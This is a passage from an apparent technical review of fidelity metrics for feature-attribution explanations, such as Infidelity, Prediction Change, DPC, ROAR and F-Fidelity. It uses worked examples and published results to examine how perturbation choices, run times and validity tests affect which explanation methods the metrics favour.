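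The settings tested make a large group possible. In a third of the tabular LIME configurations, the altered copies had a standard deviation of 1 for every feature. With 20 features, the typical distance from the original record is then about 4.5, but the width of the distance weighting was at most 1.25. Under the exponential weighting in the original LIME paper, a copy at that distance has a weight of about 0.000003 at the widest setting, and far less at the narrower ones. Unless the software rescales the weights, even a mild penalty can outweigh the data and shrink the attributions to almost nothing.

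Such a group could affect the correlation in either direction. The near-zero configurations rank low on both metrics when most working configurations have a positive DPC, which increases the apparent agreement, but they rank high on DPC and create disagreement when most have a negative one. The correlations of −0.83 and 0.70 reported for the two HELOC models might therefore partly reflect where zero falls in the range of DPC scores. Recomputing them without the near-zero configurations would test this.

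### LIME on images

If scaling was on, the narrow range of Infidelity on Inception has a different explanation. The near-zero attributions are at the upper end of the range, where scaled Infidelity equals the average squared change in the model's output. The best LIME configuration is only 0.23% lower, so it predicts almost nothing about how the model's output changes under the noise.

Part of that small advantage is an artifact of estimating the scaling constant. With 640 perturbations, the resulting bias lowers the Infidelity of a completely unrelated attribution by 0.16% on average, but does not lower the Infidelity of an attribution of zeros. About two-thirds of the range could therefore reflect only the difference between attributions of zeros and unrelated ones.

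LIME does poorly on this test because it assigns one value to each segment of an image and so can't describe how the model's score responds to different noise on each pixel within a segment. The small range of Infidelity scores therefore correctly reflects what this version of the metric measures, but it gives a user little help in choosing between LIME settings.

Iselborn and colleagues found a second group of outliers on the linear image model. The LIME configurations that did unusually well on Infidelity replaced missing segments with the dataset mean. Those that did best on DPC used the mean color of the image being explained, but had only middling Infidelity scores. Iselborn and colleagues argue that the image mean is a more local replacement and that DPC therefore led to the better choice.

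But a smaller change doesn't give more accurate information about a linear model, because its slope is the same at every distance. With either replacement, LIME measures a segment's contribution relative to a baseline, not a slope. The dataset mean can even give values closer to the slopes. If an image is much brighter than average, every pixel is far above the dataset mean, so each contribution is roughly the slope times a common factor. Subtracting the image's own mean removes that factor.

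For example, take two segments of one pixel each, with slopes 1 and 3 and values 2.5 and 1.5. The dataset mean is 0 and the image mean is 2. Replacing each pixel with the dataset mean gives contributions of 2.5 and 4.5, which have the right signs and order. Using the image mean gives 0.5 and −1.5. Under Gaussian noise with scaling, Infidelity is 3% of the worst possible score for the dataset mean and 36% for the image mean. In a dark image, using the dataset mean would reverse the signs of all the contributions, but scaling by a negative constant corrects that. The better Infidelity scores for the dataset mean may therefore have been correct, at least as a test of slopes.

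In each of these disputes, Iselborn and colleagues treat agreement as evidence that the metrics measure the same property and disagreement as evidence against Infidelity, so no correlation could have counted against DPC. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish errors in measuring a fixed target from differences in the metrics' criteria for an explanation. The disagreements over LIME could be either, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

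### The measured run times

Iselborn and colleagues timed both metrics on the Inception network with a single A100 graphics processor, repeating each measurement 20 times.

| Metric | Model runs per explanation | Mean time | Median time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 640 | 4,925 s | 5,714 s | 1,171 s |
| DPC | 40 | 594 s | 577 s | 42 s |

DPC was 8.3 times faster than Infidelity by the mean and 9.9 times faster by the median, which is the "almost tenfold" speedup. The two figures differ because Infidelity's run times varied a lot, and some runs were much faster than the typical one.

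Infidelity needed 16 times as many model runs as DPC on the images, but DPC's speedup was smaller than 16 because it used the hardware less efficiently. If both metrics processed the same 3,072 images, Infidelity completed about 400 model runs per second and DPC about 207. Iselborn and colleagues note that their DPC code lacks some of Captum's batching optimizations. With equally efficient code, the speedup could approach 16 on the images and 32 on HELOC, where Infidelity used 1,280 perturbations.

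The times exclude computing the attributions, which Iselborn and colleagues stored in advance. This makes little difference for the gradient, but a LIME explanation of an image took 1,024 model runs. Explaining an image with LIME and scoring the explanation therefore takes 1,664 runs with Infidelity and 1,064 with DPC, a ratio of only about 1.6.

### The cost of comparing many explanations

The measured speedup applies when a tester evaluates one explanation per image or reruns the model for every explanation. If the tester instead reuses the model's scores for Infidelity, each further explanation of an image needs only 640 dot products, or about 96 million multiplications, which is a small fraction of the computation in one model run. DPC still needs 40 new model runs for each explanation that ranks the features differently.

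| Explanations per image | Infidelity, new runs each time | Infidelity, runs reused | DPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 40 |
| 16 | 10,240 | 640 | 640 |
| 62 | 39,680 | 640 | 2,480 |
| 1,536 | 983,040 | 640 | 61,440 |

The two metrics require equal computation at 16 explanations per image, or at 32 with the number of perturbations used for HELOC. Running the model on the original input and the baseline only once for all explanations would save DPC two runs per explanation but would barely change these figures.

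For the 1,536 LIME settings, Infidelity with reuse needs 1/96 as many model runs as DPC. At the measured mean speeds, scoring all of them on one processor would take about 88 days with Infidelity if the model ran again for each setting, and about 11 days with DPC. With reuse, the model runs for Infidelity would take less than an hour and a half, plus a little time for the dot products. In a search of this size, DPC therefore takes more computation than Infidelity with reuse, although Iselborn and colleagues present DPC as a way to make the search for good settings feasible.

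A tester who averages over many images can also use fewer perturbations per image. With 40 perturbations per image, Infidelity takes as many model runs as DPC, and under the earlier assumptions its average over 3,072 images would have a total error of about 1.9%, barely more than with 640 perturbations. DPC needs clearly fewer model runs when the tester wants to score one or a few explanations of a particular input, because a reliable Infidelity score for a single explanation needs many perturbations.

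DPC's speed advantage over Infidelity grows when a tester wants to evaluate both local and baseline-oriented behavior. Prediction Change and DPC remove the same features in the same order, so one set of 40 model runs gives both results for an explanation, while Infidelity needs a separate set of perturbations for each behavior. Iselborn and colleagues estimate that this doubles the median speedup to about 20. If the Infidelity runs are reused across explanations of the same image, the two sets take 1,280 runs per image, and the break-even point rises from 16 explanations to 32.

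### Follow-up work

Iselborn and colleagues presented DPC in a paper accepted at SECURE-AI4H, a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the comparison and no independent study using DPC. Researchers still estimate Infidelity by sampling, as *FRInGe* did in May 2026.

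## How the choice of perturbation changes the verdict

Drawing more samples brings an Infidelity estimate closer to the true value for the perturbations the tester chose. If those perturbations don't suit the purpose, the estimate will be precise but won't measure what the tester needs to know. Prediction Change has no sampling error, but it depends just as much on what replaces a removed feature. Shanklin and colleagues include the baseline and the number of removed features in the definition of a related correlation metric.

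### The noise level in Infidelity

With Gaussian noise on all features, the attribution with the lowest Infidelity is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that this average is also the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at each point is the original model's average score under the noise. The noise level $\sigma$ therefore determines which model the attribution describes. A tiny $\sigma$ gives nearly the original model, while a large $\sigma$ averages out its kinks and small bumps.

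The score in the earlier example, $\min(z, 1)$, levels off at 1, so its slope at the input 1.1 is 0. The best attribution under noise is the probability that a noisy copy of the input falls below 1, which is $\Phi(-0.1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The table compares two candidate attributions, 0 (the gradient) and 0.5.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Best attribution | Candidate with lower Infidelity |
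|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

The order switches at a noise level of about 0.15. *FRInGe* uses 0.02 and Iselborn and colleagues use 0.2, so in this example the two published settings would produce different winners, no matter how many samples the tester drew. The settings are also comparable only if the features have the same scale. Noise of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation on standardized data, but a fifth of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

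Researchers disagree about whether smoothing makes an attribution better or worse. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) define fidelity as closeness to the plain gradient and prove an upper bound on the distance between the smoothed and plain gradients. The bound is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. By their definition, more smoothing can reduce fidelity, whereas Infidelity, computed with the same noise, gives the smoothed gradient the best possible score.

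They favor smoothing because it makes the maps more stable. When they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, the smoothed maps for the same image agreed much better than the plain gradients did. They suggest staying close to the gradient to debug a particular misclassification, and smoothing to learn something about the data that doesn't depend on one training run. The same reasoning could guide the choice of $\sigma$ in Infidelity.

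### The replacement value in Prediction Change

The three-feature score $s(z) = 3z_1 + z_2 - 2z_3$ at $x = (-1, 2, 1)$ shows how much the results depend on the replacement. The table gives the drop in score from removing each feature and, for two fixed attributions, the unweighted area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. The blur replaces each feature with the average of itself and its immediate neighbors, as if the features were points in a time series.

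| Replacement | Drop for features 1, 2, 3 | Gradient | Gradient times input | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3, 2, −2 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| A dataset mean of (−1, 0.5, 2) | 0, 1.5, 2 | −4 | 3 | 4 |
| Blur | −4.5, 1.3, 1 | −11 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Random values from 0 to 1, on average | −4.5, 1.5, −1 | −7 | 12 | 12 |
| −10 for every feature | 27, 12, −22 | 98 | −30 | 98 |
| +10 for every feature | −33, −8, 18 | −102 | 50 | 102 |

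The model and both attributions are the same in every row. With a replacement far below all the feature values, every feature moves by a similar distance in the same direction, so ranking the features by slope is best and the gradient gets the better score. With a replacement far above them, the gradient gets the worst possible area. Integrated Gradients would be optimal in every row if it used the same baseline as the test, so a tester who copies the baseline from one method gives that method an advantage.

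In the second row, feature 1 already equals the dataset mean, so removing it doesn't change the prediction, even though it has the steepest slope of the three. For an applicant with exactly average debt, the test would show no effect of debt, even if slightly more debt would change the decision. Directed Prediction Change doesn't solve this, because multiplying a change of zero by a sign still gives zero.

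Gevaert and colleagues describe the same weakness for images, where replacing a pixel with the mean may leave its information in place if the pixel is already close to the mean. Random values destroy more information, but they add fine-grained noise that natural photographs don't have. Blurring avoids the noise but may leave too much of the original image.

### When the altered input is unlike the training data

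Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, and the model has learned

$$s(z) = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} - 5(z_1 - z_2)^2 .$$

The second term is zero for every training example, so training did not penalize the model for including it. At the input (1, 1) the score is 1. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the score to −4.5. Of this 5.5 drop, 0.5 comes from the part of the formula that affects the score on real data. The other 5 comes from a combination of values that does not occur in the training data. Setting feature 2 to zero as well brings the score back up to 0.

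Removal tests produce many out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the model was trained on. When the score drops on one of these, the cause could be the lost information or the unfamiliar input. An attribution that predicts the drop arguably describes the model's real behavior accurately. But knowing how the model responds to records that couldn't exist is of little help to someone who wants to know why it gave a particular applicant a low score.

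Picard and colleagues measured how far the altered images were from the training data, using the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the 11 replacement methods they tested, those that removed more information produced images farther from the training data. The network often made a confident prediction even for an image made entirely of replacement values, so an image meant to be empty still contained evidence for some class.

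Most of the deletion score builds up while the images are still fairly normal, but about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, because insertion starts from an empty image. Insertion ranked the attribution methods more consistently across replacements than deletion did. Picard and colleagues don't take this consistency as a sign of reliability, since the insertion test may mainly reward methods that quickly restore something the network recognizes. The area between the curves includes the insertion area, so it has the same problem.

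Filling the removed region with realistic content does not always solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow in the background. If the test removes the snow, a generative model will probably fill the region with more snow, so the evidence stays. If the test removes the dog, the generative model may replace it with snow and add evidence.

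They propose optimizing an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are zero, and using its pixels as replacements. This balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the other replacements did. But the tester has to compute a new image for each network, and the optimization may not find the best one.

### Removing less and giving late steps less weight

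A tester can also stop before the input becomes too strange. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels. This saves model runs, but a MoRF curve then tests only the top of the ranking. The limit also doesn't help when a single replacement is enough to create an impossible input, as in the example with two equal features. For insertion, the limit makes the problem worse, because every image in the test is at least 85% blank if the tester restores only the first 15% of the pixels.

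Iselborn and colleagues use the area with cubic weights, which keeps the whole curve but gives the early steps more weight. With 20 steps, inputs with up to 15% of their features removed get 47% of the total weight, so more than half still falls on inputs with more features removed than Gevaert and colleagues would allow. The weighting requires no extra model runs, but no principle determines how steep it should be.

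### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, changes the model instead of the perturbation. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has seen such images in training, a drop in accuracy is more likely to mean that the removed pixels contained useful information.

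Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because it retrains the model after removing features, and so tests a different model. Suppose two features are always equal and the original model uses only the first, which makes (1, 0) the correct attribution. When feature 1 is removed, the retrained model learns to use feature 2 and is as accurate as before, so feature 1 appears not to matter. The wrong attribution (0, 1) gets the same result. ROAR can show whether the features an attribution ranks highest carry information that the other features lack, but not whether the original model used them.

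Retraining can also leak information about the class. If an attribution marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 3, and the new model can learn to recognize the digit from that shape. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, cite earlier work that identified this leakage, and they also object to how much computation ROAR takes. ROAR needs a separate model for each explanation method, so comparing the 1,536 LIME settings that Iselborn and colleagues tried on images would mean explaining the training images and training a new network 1,536 times for a single removal level.

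### Fine-tuning with random masks

F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, trains one additional model for all the explanation methods:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a share $\beta$ of all features.
2. For an explanation that selects the top $s$ of $d$ features, remove a random part of those $s$ features, but never more than $\beta d$.
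3. Measure how much the copy's accuracy falls. A large fall is good.
4. Do the same with the remaining $d - s$ features, where a small fall is good.

The share removed from the selected features is

$$\alpha^+ = \min\!\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha^+_{\text{orig}}$ is the share the tester originally asked for. For example, with 1,000 features, $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 500$, a request to remove half of the selected features would mean removing 250. The cap lowers this to 100, the most that the copy saw removed in training. Because the training masks don't depend on any explanation, the copy has no chance to learn what the shape of a method's mask says about the class.

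Zheng and colleagues tested the metric on explanations whose correct order they knew. They made six versions of a reasonably good explanation, from intact to random, by replacing more and more of it with noise. The table shows how well four metrics recovered this order for two ResNet image classifiers. The test removed the top-ranked pixels, and the results combine selections of 5% to 95% of the image. A correlation of −1 is perfect, and a positive one means that the metric tended to score the noisier versions as better. Grad-CAM makes coarse heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps.

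| Dataset and starting explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal without fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, but in three of the four cases random partial removal did equally well without fine-tuning. In those cases, most of the benefit seems to come from removing fewer pixels. When the test removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead, all four metrics recovered the order perfectly in every case. A test that uses both removal orders may therefore be less vulnerable than the table suggests.

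On text, plain removal was already nearly perfect, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to language models being robust to missing words. They recommend first measuring how accuracy changes as random parts of the input are removed, which requires no explanations, and using the simpler metric if accuracy drops little.

The objection to ROAR applies to F-Fidelity in a milder form, because the fine-tuned copy is also a different model. Fine-tuning rewards correct labels on masked inputs, but the objective doesn't keep the copy's predictions close to the original's. If the original relied on one of two duplicate features, random masking would train the copy to use both. A tester could check how often the two models agree on unaltered inputs, but agreement wouldn't show that they rely on the same features. F-Fidelity also needs training data and access to the model's weights, and its random masks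 introduce sampling error, which Prediction Change avoids.

### How far rankings move with the replacement

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed parts of the image. The area between the curves, which subtracts the result for one removal order from the result for the other, only partly reduced this dependence. Studies from 2026 suggest that its size depends on how different the methods are.

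Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested explanations of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They replaced patches with black (−10 on standardized images), white (+10) or the lowest intensity in the image. They also used attention masking, which leaves the image unchanged and blocks the selected patches inside the network. The values are areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

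| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

These results only partly support Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The same two methods lead in every column, and HiResCAM is always last of the four. The distance from a random order changes most. With black patches, the best method is only 0.009 better than random and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random, while with attention masking, all four are at least 0.095 better. A tester who used only black patches could wrongly conclude that none of the explanations contained much information.

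Poolpol and colleagues suggest that the fixed values make the images too unfamiliar. This can't be the full explanation, since white patches are just as extreme but separate the methods better. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods most, but a wider separation doesn't prove that the ranking is right, and attention masking works only for transformers. The study tests one model, with 57% accuracy, on 116 scans, so the gaps between methods may differ in size for other models.

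Møller and colleagues compared three methods on an ImageNet classifier, using noise, zeros and blur as replacements. Their own method ranked first with each replacement, followed by RISE and then Integrated Gradients. But its lead over RISE, measured as insertion area minus deletion area, was 0.20 with zeros and only 0.06 with blur. They had trained their method on all three replacements, so its lead is less informative than the order of the other two. Shifts of this size could change the order of methods whose scores are closer together, such as neighboring LIME settings.

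*ICE* (2026) compared two ways of perturbing a language model's input, deleting words and replacing them with retrieved text. Explanations usually had higher win rates with deletion on short texts and with retrieved text on long ones. A perturbation validated on short reviews may therefore not suit long documents.

The amount removed can differ between methods even when the replacement is the same. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examine tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution. For three words, the attributions (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) keep 1.8 words on average, but (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) keep only 0.9. The first set can score better on a test of whether the kept words preserve the prediction just because the model receives more of the text.

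Huang and Chan raise each attribution to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share. In the example, a power of about 2.65 turns the first set into (0.55, 0.26, 0.09), which also keeps 0.9 words on average. This correction makes the comparison fair in the amount of text but changes the proportions between the attributions. Prediction Change avoids the problem by removing the same number of features for every method, and Infidelity by drawing perturbations independently of the attribution.

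Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, recommend treating every removal score as conditional on its replacement values, regions and removal order. A tester could repeat the comparison with two or three plausible replacements and rely only on differences that appear with all of them. For Prediction Change, this doubles or triples the number of model runs, which is small to begin with.

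### Whether small Gaussian noise avoids the problem

Small noise keeps the altered input close to the original. On standardized data, adding noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ to every feature moves an input about a fifth as far as replacing every feature with its mean typically would, regardless of the number of features. In the example with two equal features, the strange term then changes the score by 0.4 on average, compared with 5 when one feature is removed. But the ordinary part of the score also changes less, typically by 0.14, so the strange term still has the larger effect. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the strange term changes the score by 0.004 and the ordinary part changes it by 0.014, so the ordinary part has the larger effect.

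Smaller noise helps here because the strange term is curved and flat at the input. It wouldn't help if the model had learned $(z_1 + z_2)/2 + 5(z_1 - z_2)$. This score also equals the shared value whenever the two features are equal, but its gradient is (5.5, −4.5). The gradient has an Infidelity of zero at every noise level, although its large opposite values describe changes that never occur in the data. Independent noise, however small, breaks the relationships between features.

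Small noise also fails to test how the model responds to larger changes. For $\min(z, 1)$ at the input 2, a test with $\sigma = 0.02$ would give an attribution of 0 a perfect score, although setting the feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the noise rarely moves the input across a kink in a ReLU network, Infidelity on the logit measures little more than the attribution's distance from the gradient, which a tester can compute without sampling.

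For some features, a small change is less realistic than a large one. The number of bankruptcies in a credit record is always a whole number, so adding noise that turns 0 into 0.02 creates an impossible record, while replacing 1 with 0 may create an ordinary one.

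## Whether fidelity metrics agree with each other and with known answers

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) calls a metric valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and reliable if it gives consistent results. A valid metric has to be reliable, but reliability is not enough. A metric that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would give the same ranking for every image without measuring fidelity. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a deep network, so researchers look for indirect evidence of validity. They compare metrics with one another, test them on models simple enough to have known explanations, and check whether people learn more from explanations with better scores.

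### Consistency from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their reliability tests from psychology. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model. They tested three metrics, but not Infidelity. Two were the average drop in probability as 100 of the 1,024 pixels were removed, one in MoRF order and the other in LeRF order. The third, which later work calls the Faithfulness Estimate, was the correlation between a pixel's attribution and the drop in probability from replacing that pixel alone.

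To find out whether a metric ranks the methods the same way for every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. The highest value was 0.48, for MoRF removal of 100 pixels, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average score over a dataset therefore says little about whether it gives the best explanation of the next image.

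A valid metric can still have a low alpha. SHAP may describe the model better than gradient times input on one image and worse on another, and the metric should then rank the two methods differently on those images.

### Agreement between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics with one another across the images, separately for each attribution method. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations over the five methods. A small drop is good in LeRF order, so metrics that agree would sometimes correlate negatively.

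| Pair of metrics | Correlation | Sign if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate and MoRF drop | 0.00 to 0.34 | Positive |
| Faithfulness Estimate and LeRF drop | −0.22 to −0.09 | Negative |
| MoRF drop and LeRF drop | 0.11 to 0.77 | Negative |
| MoRF drop with mean and with random replacement | 0.57 to 0.77 | Positive |

They conclude that the metrics don't necessarily measure the same property. Because the study covers only one model, they present it as an illustration of what can go wrong.

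The MoRF and LeRF drops have the wrong sign for agreement. One possible reason is that some predictions collapse more easily than others, whichever pixels the tester removes. Suppose the MoRF drop is $u + v$ and the LeRF drop is $u - v$, where $u$ is the fragility of the prediction and $v$ the quality of the ranking. If the two are unrelated, the correlation is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u) - \mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v)} .$$

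To produce SHAP's value of 0.77, fragility would need almost eight times the variance of quality. In this simple model, Prediction Change subtracts one drop from the other, so fragility cancels and $2v$ remains.

The average ranking of the methods also reversed between the two removal orders, and fragility can't explain this because every method was tested on the same images. Gradient times input and SHAP did best in MoRF order, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in LeRF order. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, replacing a flat area of color with the mean removes little information, which favors methods that give such areas low values. Second, gradient times input and SHAP mark some pixels as evidence against the predicted class. Removing those pixels should raise the probability, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images and could barely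 rise. On the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than a random order. Measuring the logit instead of the probability would avoid this ceiling.

Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to Infidelity, applying 14 attribution methods to 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. They computed noisy-baseline and square-removal versions of Infidelity with 1,000 perturbations per image, then correlated all the metrics across images for each method. Most correlations were low, and they conclude that Infidelity and the deletion metrics may measure different properties of an attribution. By contrast, versions of the MoRF deletion test with constant, blurred and random replacements had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with each other on ImageNet.

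With 1,000 perturbations, sampling noise is probably too small to explain Infidelity's low correlations. The units of the metrics may explain more. Doubling the three-feature score from the earlier examples also doubles gradient times input, so the explanation is as accurate as before. But its scaled Infidelity under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ worsens from 0.54 to 2.16, while its Prediction Change area improves from 10 to 20. If images differ in how strongly the score responds to changes, the two metrics can disagree about which images have good explanations and still rank the same method best for every image. Correlating them across methods within each image would test whether they agree on which method to use, which is what a practitioner has to decide. Iselborn and colleagues came closer to this by comparing how Infidelity and DPC rank configurations, and found moderate agreement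 except for LIME.

Gevaert and colleagues also found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of the same metric. They call the pairs largely redundant and suggest computing only one version to save time. Whether this is good advice depends on what the negative sign means. If they reversed the scales so that higher always means better, images with good MoRF scores tended to have bad LeRF scores, as in Tomsett and colleagues' study. Fragility could be the cause, and testers need both versions to cancel it.

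Their comparison of methods suggests that some of the disagreement is systematic. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the three collections of large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse maps of regions, did well on some metrics, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients, which produce fine-grained maps of pixels, did well on others. Random noise in the metrics would not separate the methods by how detailed their maps are.

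Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* that metrics also disagree on tabular data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) show one way this can happen. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in the output. Its average Faithfulness Estimate ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 across model accuracy groups, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. But the three methods barely differed on a MoRF removal test, where their average scores were never more than about 0.04 apart within the same accuracy group.

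Pereira and colleagues point out that Feature Ablation and the Faithfulness Estimate use similar perturbations. The near-perfect scores therefore mostly show that both make the same measurement. They don't show that Feature Ablation would predict the effect of changing several features together.

### Telling good explanations from random ones

Low correlations don't show which of two metrics is wrong. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) therefore proposes a measure of a metric's own quality, called diagnosticity. For a metric $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$, it is

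$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that the metric gives $u$ the better score when $u$ really is more faithful. In practice, the study compared explanations from real methods with random ones and assumed that the random ones were less faithful. Two metrics did best, as *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when the tester keeps only the highest-ranked features, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the tester removes them.

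Beating random explanations is a low standard, because users choose among methods that all contain some information about the model. A metric's diagnosticity also depends on whether the faithful explanations in the test are slopes, such as the gradient, or contributions, such as gradient times input. For a linear score, Infidelity with Gaussian noise always ranks the gradient above a random attribution, if the tester leaves out scaling or the random attribution isn't a multiple of the gradient. Prediction Change gives both attributions an average area of zero when the baseline is the dataset mean, so it would rank the gradient higher only about half the time if the data are symmetric around the mean. For gradient times input, the results would be nearly the opposite.

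### Models with known explanations

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024; journal publication January 2025), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover tested fidelity metrics on decision trees, whose reasoning can be followed from the root to a leaf. They trained one tree on each of two collections of 52,000 synthetic images. The images show circles, squares and crosses, on a black background in one collection and on photographed textures in the other. Each image's label is a number that depends on how many of each shape it contains.

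For each prediction, they marked the pixels that the tree checked on the way to the leaf and weighted them by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at each branching point. They considered this a perfect explanation, so a valid metric should give it a perfect score. The table shows averages over 2,000 validation images.

| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
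|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Faithfulness Correlation is the same kind of test as Sensitivity-n, and Region Perturbation is a removal test that starts with the most relevant features (MoRF). Individual Infidelity values ranged from 0 to 481 on black backgrounds and from 3 to 48 billion on textured ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current fidelity metrics are not reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textures to altered images that don't resemble the training data.

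The conclusion depends on the explanations being perfect in the sense that each metric tests, and they probably weren't. Impurity measures how useful a pixel was for sorting the training images, not how much one prediction would change without that pixel, or in which direction. Suppose a tree splits on one yes-or-no feature and predicts 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, with half of the training data on each side. The split reduces the variance of the labels by 0.09, but changing the feature from yes to no lowers the prediction by 0.6. If the attribution of 0.09 is read as a predicted drop, its Infidelity is 0.26. This penalty is correct, because an attribution of 0.6 would have an Infidelity of 0.

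The units explain most of the very large values. The label formula gives values between −0.92 and 0.92, and a tree's predictions are averages of training labels, so no perturbation can change the prediction by more than 1.84. An attribution of all zeros would therefore have an Infidelity of at most about 3.4 on either collection. The 86 million must come almost entirely from the changes predicted from the attributions, which are calculated by multiplying impurity values by pixel values. Optimal scaling would have reduced every score to 3.4 or less. One image, with the value of 48 billion, also accounts for more than a quarter of the average.

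A perfect score may not have been possible. Region Perturbation averages the fall in the model's output, so if a prediction of 0.5 can fall only to 0, no explanation can score 1. Trees also combine features, as $\min(x_1, x_2)$ does, so there may be no attribution that predicts every change correctly.

The difference between the backgrounds can't be due to unfamiliar images alone. Replacing a background pixel with black changes nothing on a black background but alters a textured image, so the test on black backgrounds includes many changes that are trivial to predict. The two experiments also used different trees and pixel values.

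A fairer test would use a model whose correct slopes or contributions follow from its formula. On the three-feature linear score, Infidelity under Gaussian noise passes when the attributions are slopes, and Prediction Change passes when they are contributions. A metric that fails on a linear model has a basic error in its definition or software, but this test doesn't show how well a metric would handle a deep network.

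Comparing metrics with theory is less direct. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proposes three principles for a faithful attribution and counts how many each method satisfies. On small networks, methods that satisfied all three usually had lower Infidelity, but low Infidelity did not guarantee that a method satisfied them. The principles are also open to dispute.

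### Whether people learn more from explanations with low Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues tested Infidelity with human participants in the paper that introduced it. They made composite pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a written caption in the other. They trained one model to rely on the animal and another to rely on the caption, and checked this by giving each model one half of the picture at a time. The caption model was 98% accurate with the caption alone and 50% accurate with the animal alone.

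Sixteen people then looked at inputs, predictions and explanations to decide which half the model was using. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of the two models and four explanations.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Share of correct answers | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
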